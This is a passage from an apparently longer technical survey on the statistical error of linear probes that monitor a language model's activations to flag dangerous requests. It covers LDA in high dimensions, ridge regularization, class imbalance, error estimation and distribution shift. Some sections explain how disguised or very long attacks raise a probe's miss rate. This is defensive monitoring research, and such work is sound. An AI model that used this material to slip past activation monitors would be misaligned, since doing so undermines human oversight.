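The middle factor comes from error in estimating the class means. Rescaling the activations to make Σ the identity matrix gives them a variance of 1 in every direction. Each class average comes from n/2 examples, so each of its p coordinates has an error with variance 2/n. The squared errors add up to about 2p/n = 2γ for each class and 4γ for the difference between the averages. In thousands of dimensions, this random error is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so their squared lengths add,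 and the estimated difference has a squared length of about Δ² + 4γ. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true differences is therefore about Δ/√(Δ² + 4γ).

The last factor, √(1 − γ), comes from inverting the covariance matrix. In the rescaled activations the true variance is 1 in every direction, but the sample variances along the principal directions of Σ̂ range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². At γ = 0.5 they run from 0.09 to 2.91. LDA divides by these sample variances, so it gives almost 12 times too much weight to the direction in which the training examples varied least. The inverse variances average 1/(1 − γ), and their squares average 1/(1 − γ)³. The distance between the two classes' mean scores is proportional to the first average, and the standard deviation of the scores is proportional to the square root of the second, so the ratio of distance to standard deviation is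 multiplied by √(1 − γ).

The table applies the formulas to a probe that reads 4,000 activations, with Δ = 3 and a best possible error of 6.7%. The last column shows results for a regularized version of LDA, explained in the next part. That column and the row for γ = 2 assume uncorrelated activations with a variance of 1.

| γ | Training examples | Only means estimated | Only covariance estimated | LDA | Regularized LDA, λ = 1 |
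|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 7.1% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 8.7% | 14.4% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 10.6% | 50% | 50% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 13.8% | 22.7% | 29.3% | 16.0% |

To keep the error of plain LDA within one percentage point of the best possible, the service needs about 15 training examples per feature, or 59,000 in total. Most of these are needed to estimate the covariance matrix. For γ < 1, estimating the covariance adds more error than estimating the means whenever Δ² > 4(1 − γ), which is always true when the separation Δ is above 2.

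The service could avoid this cost by not estimating the covariance at all. It would use the difference between the two class averages as its weights. Wang and Jiang show that if the activations are uncorrelated with equal variances, this simpler rule always beats LDA, because it has the same error without the factor √(1 − γ). If the activations are correlated, the simpler rule loses accuracy by ignoring that. Dobriban and Wager compare the worst cases of the two rules for a given distance between the class means. They assume that the variances along the principal directions average 1 and lie between k₁ and k₂. The simpler rule has the better worst case if

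α² + 1 > (1 − γ)(k₁ + k₂ − k₁k₂)

where α is half the distance between the class means. Suppose that this distance is 3 and the variances range from 0.1 to 10. With 4,000 features, LDA then has the better worst case only above about 6,200 training examples.

Another option is to assume that only a few features matter. Wang and Jiang cite a result for one such method, in which the relative excess error is at most of order Δ²s√(log p / n), where s is the number of nonzero weights in the best rule. If s is small, p can be far larger than n. But a language model may not represent danger in so few activations, and the method is likely to do badly if s is large.

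Estimation error does more harm at the strict thresholds that monitors use. Dobriban and Wager describe this error as an angle θ between the trained weights and the best weights, measured after rescaling. For γ < 1 and equal class sizes, cos θ is the product of the two factors above, and it reduces the separation from Δ to Δ cos θ. If the service sets the threshold for a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, the miss rate is Φ(2.33 − Δ cos θ), which is 25.0% with the best weights, 32.3% with 40,000 training examples, and 65.8% with 8,000. The AUROC falls much less, from 0.983 with the best weights to 0.976 with 40,000 examples and 0.913 with 8,000.

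### The peak where examples equal features

As γ approaches 1 from either side, the error of LDA approaches 50%. When n is only slightly larger than p, some of the sample variances are close to zero, and dividing by them makes the weights almost pure noise. When n is well below p, the pseudo-inverse leaves out the directions with no variation, and the remaining sample variances are well away from zero. The error therefore falls as γ rises above 1, but it eventually rises again because there are too few examples to estimate the means.

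For Δ = 3, the lowest error with fewer training examples than features is 28.9%, at γ = 1.7. With 4,000 features, this takes about 2,350 examples. If the service then collected more, the error would rise to 50% at 4,000 examples and return to 28.9% only at about 4,900. A developer who stopped at 4,000 might blame the new examples for an increase caused by the training method.

The usual remedy is ridge regularization. It adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of Σ̂ before inverting it, so that no direction has a variance close to zero. For uncorrelated activations with a variance of 1, Wang and Jiang's formula replaces the factor √(1 − γ) with

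√( 2s / (s + t) ), where t = 1 + γ + λ and s = √(t² − 4γ)

At γ = 1, a ridge with λ = 1 lowers the error from 50% to 12.4%. Cheng and colleagues find that a very weak ridge (λ = 10⁻⁴) lowers the peak in error but does not remove it, while λ = 1 removes it.

Even a tiny λ changes the rule when there are more features than examples. The pseudo-inverse ignores the directions in which the training examples don't vary within their classes, whereas a tiny λ multiplies those directions by 1/λ, so they dominate the rest. By Wang and Jiang's formula with γ = 2 and Δ = 3, the error approaches 22.0% as λ shrinks towards zero, compared with 29.3% for the pseudo-inverse.

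No single λ is best for every monitor. In the table, a larger λ is always better because the true covariance matrix is the identity, which a very large λ effectively assumes. When activations are correlated, a large λ discards useful information about the correlations. Wang and Jiang simulated 100 correlated features and moved the difference between the classes from a high-variance direction to a low-variance one. The best possible error was 10% each time, but λ affected the actual error differently for each direction. Dobriban and Wager compared two covariance structures with the same best possible error, 1%, and a similar ratio of largest to smallest variance, but regularized LDA performed far worse on one than on the other. A service can't determine the best λ from a summary of its activations, so it has to choose λ on validation data.

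### Where the formulas come from

Dobriban and Wager recount that in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov suggested that Y. Blagovechenskij and a doctoral student, A. Deev, study LDA with n and p growing together. In 1967, Sarunas Raudys derived the error of the simpler rule that doesn't estimate covariance, for uncorrelated features. Deev in 1970 and Raudys in 1972 derived the error of LDA itself. In 2004, Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina showed that LDA becomes no better than random guessing if p/n grows without limit.

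Dobriban and Wager obtained explicit formulas for the error of regularized linear discriminant analysis (LDA) by assuming that the difference between the class means is random, with a small independent contribution from each feature. Wang and Jiang dropped that assumption. Elkhalil, Kammoun and colleagues (2017), in *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, allowed the two classes to have different covariance matrices, and their formulas predicted the error on images of handwritten digits with good accuracy. They also found that regularized LDA does not seem to benefit from a difference between the covariance matrices. A linear probe would miss most of the difference between dangerous and harmless requests if they differed mainly in how much they vary.

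### Unequal classes and label shift

So far the training set has had equal numbers of harmless and dangerous examples, but most services have far fewer dangerous ones. Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of harmless and dangerous training examples, and let γ₀ = p/n₀ and γ₁ = p/n₁. The imbalance moves LDA's threshold in two ways.

One of them is a bias. The average of the smaller class is noisier, so it lies farther from new requests, including those of its own class. LDA then assigns too few requests to that class. Wang and Jiang calculate that this lowers the score by an average of

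(n − 2)/(n − p − 3) · (p/(2n₁) − p/(2n₀))

and they correct the rule by adding this amount back. Suppose the service has 4,000 dangerous and 36,000 harmless examples, again with 4,000 features and Δ = 3. Without the correction, the probe misses 11.3% of dangerous requests and flags 7.0% of harmless ones. With it, both rates are 9.0%. The average of the two rates hardly changes, so a developer who looked only at that average would not notice the extra misses.

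LDA also shifts the threshold deliberately, normally raising an alarm only if the score exceeds ln(n₀/n₁). This threshold is right if dangerous requests are as rare in the target as in the training set. In the example, without Wang and Jiang's correction, it increases the miss rate to 26.8% and lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.9%. The overall error falls from 7.4% to 4.4% if 10% of the traffic is dangerous, but is 14.4% if half is.

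Cheng and colleagues prove the general result for label shift, where the base rate in the target differs from the one in training. For γ < 1, the miss rate tends to

Φ( √(1 − γ) · [(1 − γ) ln(n₀/n₁) − (Δ² + γ₀ − γ₁)/2] / √(Δ² + γ₀ + γ₁) )

The false-alarm rate has the same formula with 0 and 1 exchanged. The theorem as printed has the sign of γ₀ − γ₁ reversed, so the formula here follows the proof. The overall error is π times the miss rate plus (1 − π) times the false-alarm rate, where π is the target's base rate.

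The paper uses this theorem to ask whether a developer should discard examples of the larger class to balance the training set. It fixes the number of examples in the smaller class, adds up to ten times as many of the larger class, and calculates the error on a target with equal classes. The result depends on the number of features per example of the smaller class. For Δ = 3, the three phases are:

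| Features per example of the smaller class | Error as the larger class grows |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Falls slightly, then rises |
| 2 to 3.4 | Rises, then falls |
| Above 3.4, up to a further limit | Falls, rises, then falls again |

The boundary at 2 is the same for every Δ. The other one is

γ_b = (12 − Δ² + √(Δ⁴ + 40Δ² + 144)) / 8

The first boundary is two features per example of the smaller class. There, a balanced training set has exactly as many examples as features, so it starts at the peak. With fewer features per example, it starts on the safe side of the peak, with more examples than features. The second boundary is exactly twice the value of γ at which the balanced error is lowest beyond the peak. That value of γ is 1.7 for Δ = 3. Between the boundaries, every added example moves the training set closer to the peak. Suppose the service has 1,600 dangerous and 1,600 harmless examples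 for 4,000 features. The error is 31.5%, and adding 800 harmless examples raises it to 50%.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that discarding data helps in the second phase when the imbalance is moderate, but hurts in the second and third phases when the larger class is eight to ten times the size of the smaller one. In the first phase, discarding appears to help when the imbalance is severe. With 8,000 dangerous examples, the error is 10.9% if there are also 8,000 harmless examples and 13.5% if there are 80,000. The 13.5% is the average of a 25.6% miss rate and a 1.4% false-alarm rate.

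But in that phase all of the damage comes from the threshold. If the service keeps the 80,000 harmless examples and resets the threshold to equalize the two error rates, both are 7.7%, lower than with the balanced set. With a reset threshold and γ < 1, adding harmless examples always helps, because it improves the estimates of the covariance and of the harmless mean. So a service that sets its threshold on a separate calibration set has no reason to discard harmless training data if it has more examples than features. Near the peak, regularization helps but a new threshold doesn't, because the weights themselves are noise. Cheng and colleagues find that the three phases disappear with λ = 1.

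The paper also reports training small neural networks to tell a handwritten 3 from an 8, and horses from deer, while varying the size of one class. The error on balanced test images first fell and then rose as the imbalance grew. The paper presents this as support for its third phase, but the same curve would appear in the first phase or with strong regularization, and it lacks the final fall that distinguishes the third phase. The experiment does support the claim that discarding data from the larger class can make a classifier worse.

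### When the classes themselves move

Label shift leaves the distribution within each class alone. A harder case is one in which the dangerous requests themselves change, for example because attackers start to disguise them. Suppose the service has fixed its weights w and a threshold c, and the probe raises an alarm when wᵀx > c. In the target, dangerous requests follow a Gaussian distribution with a new mean μ₁′ and a new covariance matrix Σ′. Any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the score of a random dangerous request has mean wᵀμ₁′ and variance wᵀΣ′w. The probability that this score is at most c is

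miss rate = Φ( (c − wᵀμ₁′) / √(wᵀΣ′w) )

Dobriban and Wager use the same formula for any fixed linear rule on unshifted classes, and Elkhalil and colleagues use a version with a separate covariance matrix for each class. The formula also applies after a shift, with the new mean and covariance substituted for the old ones. It is exact for any number of features and any method the service used to obtain w, because it does not rely on a limit.

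Take a probe whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, with a mean of −1.5 for harmless requests and 1.5 for dangerous ones. The threshold is 0. Both error rates are 6.7%. Now suppose that both means fall by 0.5, to −2 and 1:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Average of the two | 6.7% | 9.1% |
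| Accuracy, 0.1% dangerous | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The miss rate more than doubles, but the average error increases by only 2.4 percentage points because false alarms become rarer. At a realistic base rate, the probe's accuracy improves. The AUROC doesn't change because both classes' scores shift by the same amount and overlap as much as before.

This shift changes the distribution of scores within each class, so it isn't label shift. It also changes the chance that a request with a given score is dangerous, so it isn't covariate shift in the scores either. For example, if the classes are equally common, a request that scores −0.25 has a 32% chance of being dangerous before the shift and a 68% chance afterwards. Corrections for either kind of shift would therefore rely on a false assumption, even though the service's policy hasn't changed.

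The miss rate also depends on the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation for dangerous requests doubles while their mean stays at 1.5, the miss rate rises to 22.7%. Larger shifts than these happen in practice. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe missed nearly all very long attacks. If its scores were Gaussian with a constant spread, their mean would have to be about 3.5 standard deviations lower for very long attacks than for short ones.

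The size of a shift in the activations is a poor guide to its effect, because only the part along the weight vector w changes the mean score. If the mean of 4,000 uncorrelated activations moves by ten standard deviations in a random direction, the mean score typically moves by only 10/√4,000, or about 0.16 standard deviations. A shift of half a standard deviation exactly along w moves the mean score about three times as far, and would be much harder to detect in the activations as a whole.

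More training data from the source can't remove the effect of the shift. In the limit of large n and p, if both class means move by t standard deviations along the best direction, towards the harmless side, the miss rate of LDA tends to Φ(−(Δ/2 − t) cos θ). Only cos θ depends on the training set. For 4,000 features, equal class sizes, Δ = 3 and t = 0.5:

| Source training examples | Miss rate before the shift | Miss rate after the shift | False-alarm rate after the shift |
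|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 16.9% | 26.1% | 10.0% |
| 40,000 | 8.2% | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| 400,000 | 6.8% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Going from 8,000 to 40,000 examples is worth the effort with or without the shift. Another 360,000 labels reduce the miss rate after the shift by less than two percentage points. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.5 would bring the probe with unlimited training data back to 6.7% misses without retraining, but the service needs data from the target to know how far to move it. Extra test labels from the source would only narrow the confidence interval around the miss rate before the shift.

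## Can the training data reveal a classifier's error?

The chat service may have only a few dozen dangerous examples, and any it sets aside for testing can't be used for training. Statisticians have several ways to use the same examples both to train a classifier and to estimate its error. Much of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from genomics, where a study may have 50 patients and thousands of genes.

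Let ε be the true error of the trained classifier on the source, and ε̂ an estimate computed from its training data. Both change from one training set to the next. The bias is the average of ε̂ − ε over training sets, and the root-mean-square error combines it with the variance of ε̂ − ε:

RMS = √( bias² + Var(ε̂ − ε) )

Var(ε̂ − ε) = Var(ε̂) + Var(ε) − 2ρ √( Var(ε̂) Var(ε) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the estimate and the true error. An unbiased estimate can still be far from the error of the one classifier the service has, especially if the estimate varies a lot and ρ is low.

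### Testing on the training examples

The simplest estimate of a classifier's error, called resubstitution, is its error rate on its own training examples. This is usually too low, because the classifier was fitted to those examples. *The Illusion of Distribution-Free Small-Sample Classification in Genomics* (Dougherty, Zollanvari and Braga-Neto, 2011) points out that the estimate is zero for nearest-neighbour classification, whatever the true error. This method gives each case the label of the closest training example, and each training example is its own nearest neighbour.

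For a linear classifier with a fixed number of features p, resubstitution does converge to the true error as the number of examples n grows. Ghane and Braga-Neto (2021), in *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation*, give the standard guarantee, which holds for any distribution. The chance that the gap exceeds τ is at most

8 (n + 1)^(p + 1) exp(−nτ²/32)

For a probe that reads 4,000 activations, ruling out a gap of ten percentage points between training error and true error at 95% confidence would take about 250 million examples. This bound is very loose, but the Gaussian model below shows that the resubstitution estimate, which is the error on the training data, is far too low for a probe of this size.

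One repair, bolstered resubstitution, spreads each training example into a small cloud of probability and counts the share of the cloud on the wrong side of the boundary as error. An example that the classifier only just gets right then contributes almost half an error. The size of the clouds has to be tuned, since the estimate is too low if they are too small and too high if they are too large.

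### Leaving examples out

In k-fold cross-validation, the service splits its n examples into k parts and trains k classifiers, each on all but one part. It then counts each classifier's errors on the part left out. These classifiers have fewer training examples than the final one, which is trained on all n. On average, the estimate equals the true error of a classifier trained on n − n/k examples. Leave-one-out is the case k = n. *Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* (Braga-Neto, 2009), a review, covers this general result.

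The resulting bias is usually small and pessimistic, but it can be very large for plain LDA near the peak, where the number of examples equals the number of features. With 4,000 features, 8,000 examples and a separation of Δ = 3, the true error is 16.9%. By the limit formula of the previous section, leave-one-out gives 16.9% on average, ten-fold cross-validation 18.5% and five-fold 20.8%, but two-fold gives 50% because each half contains exactly 4,000 examples. The bias can also be optimistic. With 4,400 examples the true error is 35.1%, but two-fold cross-validation gives 28.9% if the activations are uncorrelated, because training on 2,200 examples puts the classifier on the other side of the peak. A single split into a training half and a test half has the same problem, since it gives an unbiased estimate for the classifier trained on half the data, as Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016)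 note in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*.

The bootstrap draws n examples from the training set with replacement, trains on the draw and tests on the examples that it left out. After many draws, the average error is ε̂₀. A draw contains only 63.2% of the distinct examples on average, so ε̂₀ tends to be too high. The .632 estimator, which *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers* describes, offsets this with the optimism of resubstitution:

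ε̂ = 0.368 × resubstitution + 0.632 × ε̂₀

The mixture fails when resubstitution is too optimistic. If the labels are coin flips, a nearest-neighbour classifier has a true error of 50%, but resubstitution estimates 0% and the mixture estimates 31.6%. A variant called .632+ is meant for classifiers that overfit this strongly.

All of these methods underestimate error if information from the left-out examples leaks into training. *Prediction error estimation* argues that an influential 2004 comparison by Braga-Neto and Dougherty selected features outside the resampling, which made its conclusions unsuitable for data with many features. A service that uses all its labels to pick the best layer and then cross-validates only the final fit has the same problem.

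Duplicates can also leak test data into training. *Estimating misclassification error* (Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues, 2012) tested a method that runs cross-validation inside bootstrap samples, where copies of one case can land in both the training and the test part. The method substantially underestimated error, whereas ordinary k-fold cross-validation modestly overestimated it. Paraphrases of one synthetic prompt could make ordinary cross-validation underestimate error too, so a service should keep them all in the same fold.

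### Accuracy in small samples

Braga-Neto compared the estimators on 20 training examples, ten per class. The classifier sorted cases into bins and gave each bin the most common label among its training examples. Adding bins makes the classifier more complex. The bin probabilities followed a power law, adjusted so that the true error averaged about 20%.

| Estimator | Bias | Spread of ε̂ − ε | RMS |
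|---|---|---|---|
| Resubstitution | Most optimistic, and worse with more bins | Smallest | With about four bins, below cross-validation and level with the bootstrap |
| Leave-one-out and repeated four-fold cross-validation | Almost none | Largest | Above the bootstrap |
| .632 bootstrap | Optimistic when there are many bins | Between the others | Below cross-validation |

The ranking also depends on the sample size. In a similar model with a best possible error of 20%, Dougherty and colleagues found that resubstitution had a lower RMS than leave-one-out with four bins. With eight bins, resubstitution had the lower RMS only with 35 or more examples, and with 16 bins leave-one-out was better at every sample size they plotted. Near-unbiasedness is therefore a weak reason to choose cross-validation when there are few examples.

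In Braga-Neto's review, the correlation between a classifier's estimated and true error was generally below 0.3 for both resubstitution and leave-one-out. For leave-one-out with 20 examples and 32 bins, the correlation was negative, so training sets that produced worse classifiers tended to produce lower error estimates.

*Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* reports a similar result on real data from the breast tumours of 295 patients. The researchers trained LDA on 50 patients, estimated its error by leave-one-out, measured its error on the other 245, and repeated this 10,000 times. The estimates varied widely and were almost unrelated to the measured errors. As a result, according to *On optimal Bayesian classification and risk estimation under multiple classes*, researchers who try several classification methods and report the one with the lowest estimate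 severely underestimate its error.

These experiments used far fewer examples than most safety probes have. Cross-validation should be much more precise for a service with thousands of examples per class. But a miss rate is estimated only from the dangerous examples, and a service may have only 30 of those.

Dougherty and colleagues go further, arguing that an error estimate from a small training set is "essentially meaningless" unless researchers state their assumptions about the distribution, because the guarantees that hold for every distribution are too weak. For the bin classifier, the general bound on the RMS of leave-one-out is about 0.6 with 100 examples and still 0.18 with 10,000. For resubstitution with four bins, guaranteeing an RMS of 0.12 takes 1,667 examples under the general bound, but only 40 if the bin probabilities follow the power law.

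This argument is convincing for estimates that reuse the training data. It doesn't apply to a separate test set, where binomial bounds on the error hold for any distribution and any sample size. So a service with few examples can either state and defend a statistical model of its data, or set aside some training examples for testing.

### The plug-in estimate and its correction

The Gaussian model of the previous section offers an estimate that counts no errors at all. The plug-in estimate takes the best possible error, Φ(−Δ/2), and replaces Δ with the separation D of the fitted Gaussians:

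D² = (x̄₁ − x̄₀)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₀)

where x̄₀ and x̄₁ are the class averages of the training examples. With equal class sizes, as n and p grow with p/n = γ < 1, D² doesn't tend to Δ² but to

(Δ² + 4γ) / (1 − γ)

Noise in the averages adds 4γ to the estimated squared distance between the classes, and inverting the noisy covariance matrix multiplies the result by 1/(1 − γ). Both effects make the classes look farther apart than they are. For Δ² = 9 and γ = 0.5, the estimate D² tends to 22 and the plug-in error tends to Φ(−√22/2), about 1%. The classifier's true error is 16.9%, and the lowest error any classifier could achieve is 6.7%.

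| γ | Training examples for 4,000 features | Limit of D² | Plug-in error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 10.4 | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 22 | 1.0% | 16.9% |
| 0.9 | 4,444 | 126 | Below 0.0001% | 34.4% |

With fewer training examples, the classifier's actual error rises but the plug-in estimate of that error falls. The resubstitution estimate, which is the error rate on the training data, has the same limit as the plug-in estimate in this model. The training scores of each class have variance D² and a mean D²/2 from the threshold, so a share Φ(−D/2) of them falls on the wrong side.

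Because the bias depends only on Δ and γ, the service can remove it. Solving the limit of D² for the true separation gives

Δ² = (1 − γ)D² − 4γ

In the example, this is 0.5 × 22 − 2 = 9. Inserting the result in the limit formula for the error of LDA gives

error = Φ( −[(1 − γ)D² − 4γ] / (2D) )

which is 16.9%, the true error. The service needs only D, n and p, and doesn't have to hold out any examples or retrain the probe.

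Such a formula is called a generalized consistent estimator, or G-estimator. It converges to the true error when n and p grow together, whereas an ordinary consistent estimator only has to converge for a fixed p. *Weight Vector Tuning and Asymptotic Analysis of Binary Linear Classifiers* (2021) derives such estimators term by term, calculating the limits of the plug-in term and the true term and adding the difference to the plug-in term. For example, the average score of the harmless training examples is too far from the threshold by tr(Σ₀Σ̂⁻¹)/n₀, where Σ₀ is the covariance of the harmless class and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Since Σ₀ is unknown, this correction must also be estimated with a G-estimator.

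### Regularized and projected discriminants

Elkhalil and colleagues derived a G-estimator for LDA with a ridge, which also allows the two classes to have different covariance matrices. It is simplest when the classes have equal sizes and a shared covariance. Let w = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹(x̄₁ − x̄₀) be the trained weights. Let M be half the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and S = √(wᵀΣ̂w) the standard deviation of the training scores within a class. The plug-in error is Φ(−M/S), and the corrected one is

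Φ( −[(1 − a)M − 2a] / S ), where a = tr[ Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ] / n

The trace is the effective number of features that the ridge leaves in use. Without a ridge, the trace equals p, so a = γ and the formula reduces to the one for plain LDA. Under a strong ridge, a is close to zero, but M shrinks in the same proportion, so the correction still matters. With γ = 0.5, λ = 1, Δ = 3 and uncorrelated activations of variance 1, a is 0.22. The plug-in error is 2.2% and the corrected error is 9.9%, which matches the true error in the previous section's table. As λ goes to infinity, the plug-in error approaches 4.9% and the corrected error approaches 8.7%. A service can compare many values of λ this way without cross-validating each one.

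*Asymptotic Analysis of an Ensemble of Randomly Projected Linear Discriminants* (Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to a classifier that projects the data onto many random low-dimensional subspaces, runs LDA in each and averages the scores. Its G-estimator estimates both the error of one trained classifier and the average error over training sets. Niyazi and colleagues used it to choose the subspace dimension on synthetic data and three real data sets. In the limit, the ensemble is a form of regularized LDA, so it can't outperform LDA with a well-tuned ridge penalty.

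The corrections assume Gaussian classes and independent examples. If half of the 8,000 examples were exact copies of the other half, the service would use γ = 0.5 instead of the correct value of 1, and the corrected error would be far too low.

### What a prior adds

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters θ of the two classes. The training data turn it into a posterior, and the estimate is the average true error under that posterior:

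ε̂ = E[ ε(θ) | training data ]

This estimate is called the minimum-mean-square-error estimator because no other estimate has a smaller mean squared error, averaged over the prior. The posterior also gives the variance of the true error for the particular training set, which provides a margin of error for the estimate.

Both benefits depend on the prior. *Moments and Root-Mean-Square Error of the Bayesian MMSE Estimator of Classification Error* (Zollanvari and Dougherty, 2013) analyses the estimator for LDA with a known covariance matrix Σ. Each class mean has a Gaussian prior with a centre chosen in advance and covariance Σ/ν. This prior acts like ν extra training examples at its centre.

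With 4,000 features, a very small ν makes the two means almost certain to be very far apart, so it isn't a cautious choice even though it leaves the means almost unrestricted. By Zollanvari and Dougherty's formula, the estimate for Δ = 3 and γ = 0.5 then tends to 4.9%, the same as the plug-in error, although the true error with a known covariance is 8.7%.

Now suppose that the prior has the same centre for both classes, equally far from the two true means. It favours no direction and expresses only an expected squared separation, 2p/ν. Writing this as s², the formula becomes

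Φ( −√(Δ² + 4γ) / (2(1 + 4γ/s²)) )

| Separation s expected under the prior | Bayesian estimate | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 8.7% |
| Unlimited | 4.9% | 8.7% |

The estimate is exact when the expected separation is correct. A G-estimator estimates the separation from the data instead, so an expected value adds little when there are thousands of examples and features. It is more useful in small samples, where D² is so noisy that the corrected squared separation can be negative. A developer who has trained probes for similar dangers may have a reasonable idea of what separation to expect.

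Zollanvari and Dougherty's analysis doesn't cover estimating the covariance matrix, which is the larger data requirement for most probes. They knew of no result for the RMS when the matrix is unknown, and warned that finding one may be difficult. They also assume that the base rate is known, because it can't be estimated from a training set with a fixed number of examples from each class.

### One estimate for every target

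All of these estimates use the source training data, and some also use a model or a prior. In the previous section's example, a shift raised the miss rate of the probe trained on 40,000 examples from 8.2% to 17.7%. Leave-one-out and the corrected plug-in formula both give about 8.2% before the shift, and the same figure afterwards because the training set hasn't changed.

A separate test set from the source would also give 8.2%. A Bayesian estimate could include a prior over possible shifts, but source data alone can't show which shift will occur, so the service would be as uncertain about the shift after training as before.

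## When do results for linear discriminants hold for deep networks?

The LDA formulas assume Gaussian classes, but they can still be accurate on real activations for a classifier that is linear in its features. This requires that the training labels were not used to learn those features, and that the classifier's scores are approximately normally distributed within each class. A linear probe on a frozen language model meets the first condition, but a fully fine-tuned network doesn't.

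### Probes, retrained last layers and fine-tuned networks

A linear probe's features don't depend on the service's labels, because training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the service also uses the labels to pick the best layer, the features do depend on them, but choosing among a few dozen layers does limited harm.

A retrained last layer is an intermediate case. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which the developer trains a whole network, discards its final linear layer and fits a new one on held-out data. The second stage is logistic regression on fixed features, so the theory applies to it as it does to a probe. If the developer instead refits the layer on the examples that trained the network, the features already depend on those examples' labels, and the examples can look better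 separated than new ones.

Fine-tuning changes the features while it learns from the labels, so no fixed set of p features exists to put into the formulas. Retraining several of the last layers, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did, has the same problem. The resulting error can also be very different. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, compared three ways to adapt image networks to new data sets:

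| Data set and network | Linear regression on last-layer activations | Linear regression on gradient features | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The gradient features of an image are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight. They are fixed before training, so this method is linear too, and it comes much closer to fine-tuning. A formula that predicted the last-layer error exactly would still be off by a factor of about two or three for most of the fine-tuned networks.

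### Why scores can be normal when activations are not

Gaussian universality is the finding that a method's error stays the same when you replace the real data with Gaussian data that have the same means and covariances. The main step in the argument is that a probe's score wᵀx, a sum of thousands of terms, is nearly normal if each term contributes little and the terms depend only weakly on one another. This follows from the central limit theorem and holds even if no single activation is normal. The formula for the miss rate then applies, because the probe's errors depend on x only through the score.

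Training also has to behave as it would on Gaussian data. Removing one of n training examples barely changes the weights, and the removed example is new data for the classifier trained on the rest. Its score under that classifier is therefore nearly normal too, and that score determines how the example affects the weights when it is included in training.

*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) gave an early formal statement of this property. For classification, the score must be nearly normal within each class for every weight vector that training might produce. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) calls this the crucial assumption of its theorems. The assumption is hard to check in advance because the weights depend on training. A trained probe gives more weight to the directions that separate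 the classes, and if there are only a few of those, the central limit theorem gives no reason to expect a nearly normal score.

The argument also fails if all of a request's activations share a random scale factor that varies between requests. The scores of requests with the same factor can be normally distributed, but the scores of all requests together follow a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

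### The linear factor mixture model

Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, worked out when universality holds in a model that includes Gaussian classes as a special case. Let y be 1 for a dangerous request and −1 for a harmless one. The activations are

x = Σ (y s_k + e_k) v_k, summed over k = 1, …, p

The vectors v_k are fixed, and the noise terms e_k are independent and symmetric, with mean 0 and variance 1. A few factors, q of them, are informative: they have s_k > 0, so their average depends on the class. The other p − q factors are pure noise. As n and p grow together, the score of a new request behaves like

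y m + σẽ + Σ ψ_k e_k, summed over k = 1, …, q

where m, σ and the ψ_k are constants and ẽ is a standard normal variable. The thousands of noise factors average out into ẽ whatever their distributions. The noise in the informative factors doesn't average out, because there are few of them and the trained weights point towards them.

The error on data like the training data matches the error in the Gaussian case if and only if the informative factors are normally distributed within each class.

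The second concerns the trained classifier itself, compared with one trained on Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances. If training minimises the squared difference between scores and labels, the two classifiers have the same error on any given test set, even one from a shifted target. With other losses, such as the logistic loss, this holds only if the informative factors are normally distributed. The Gaussian formulas give the Gaussian-trained classifier's error on Gaussian data, but either classifier's error may be higher or lower on real requests.

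The square-loss result covers LDA, because LDA is least squares in disguise. Least squares with a ridge λ and an offset gives weights proportional to

(Σ̂ + c ddᵀ + λI)⁻¹ d, where d = x̄₁ − x̄₀

for some constant c > 0. The extra term c ddᵀ changes only the length of this vector, so its direction is that of regularized LDA, (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹d. With equal class sizes, the thresholds agree too. The angle θ between the trained and best weights is therefore the same for non-Gaussian data in this model. Only the last step of the LDA formulas, which turns the angle into an error rate with Φ, needs normal scores.

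That last step can matter a great deal. Take the LDA probe with 4,000 features, 40,000 training examples and a separation of Δ = 3, and suppose that one factor carries all the information. The score is then

cos θ (1.5y + e₁) + sin θ ẽ, with cos θ = 0.93

The table varies the distribution of e₁. The class means, the covariance and the trained weights are the same in every row.

| Informative factor within each class | Error at the midpoint threshold | Miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
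|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.2% | 32.3% |
| Two equal clusters, one standard deviation either side of the mean | 5.3% | 16.5% |
| Heavy-tailed (Laplace) | 7.0% | 44.3% |

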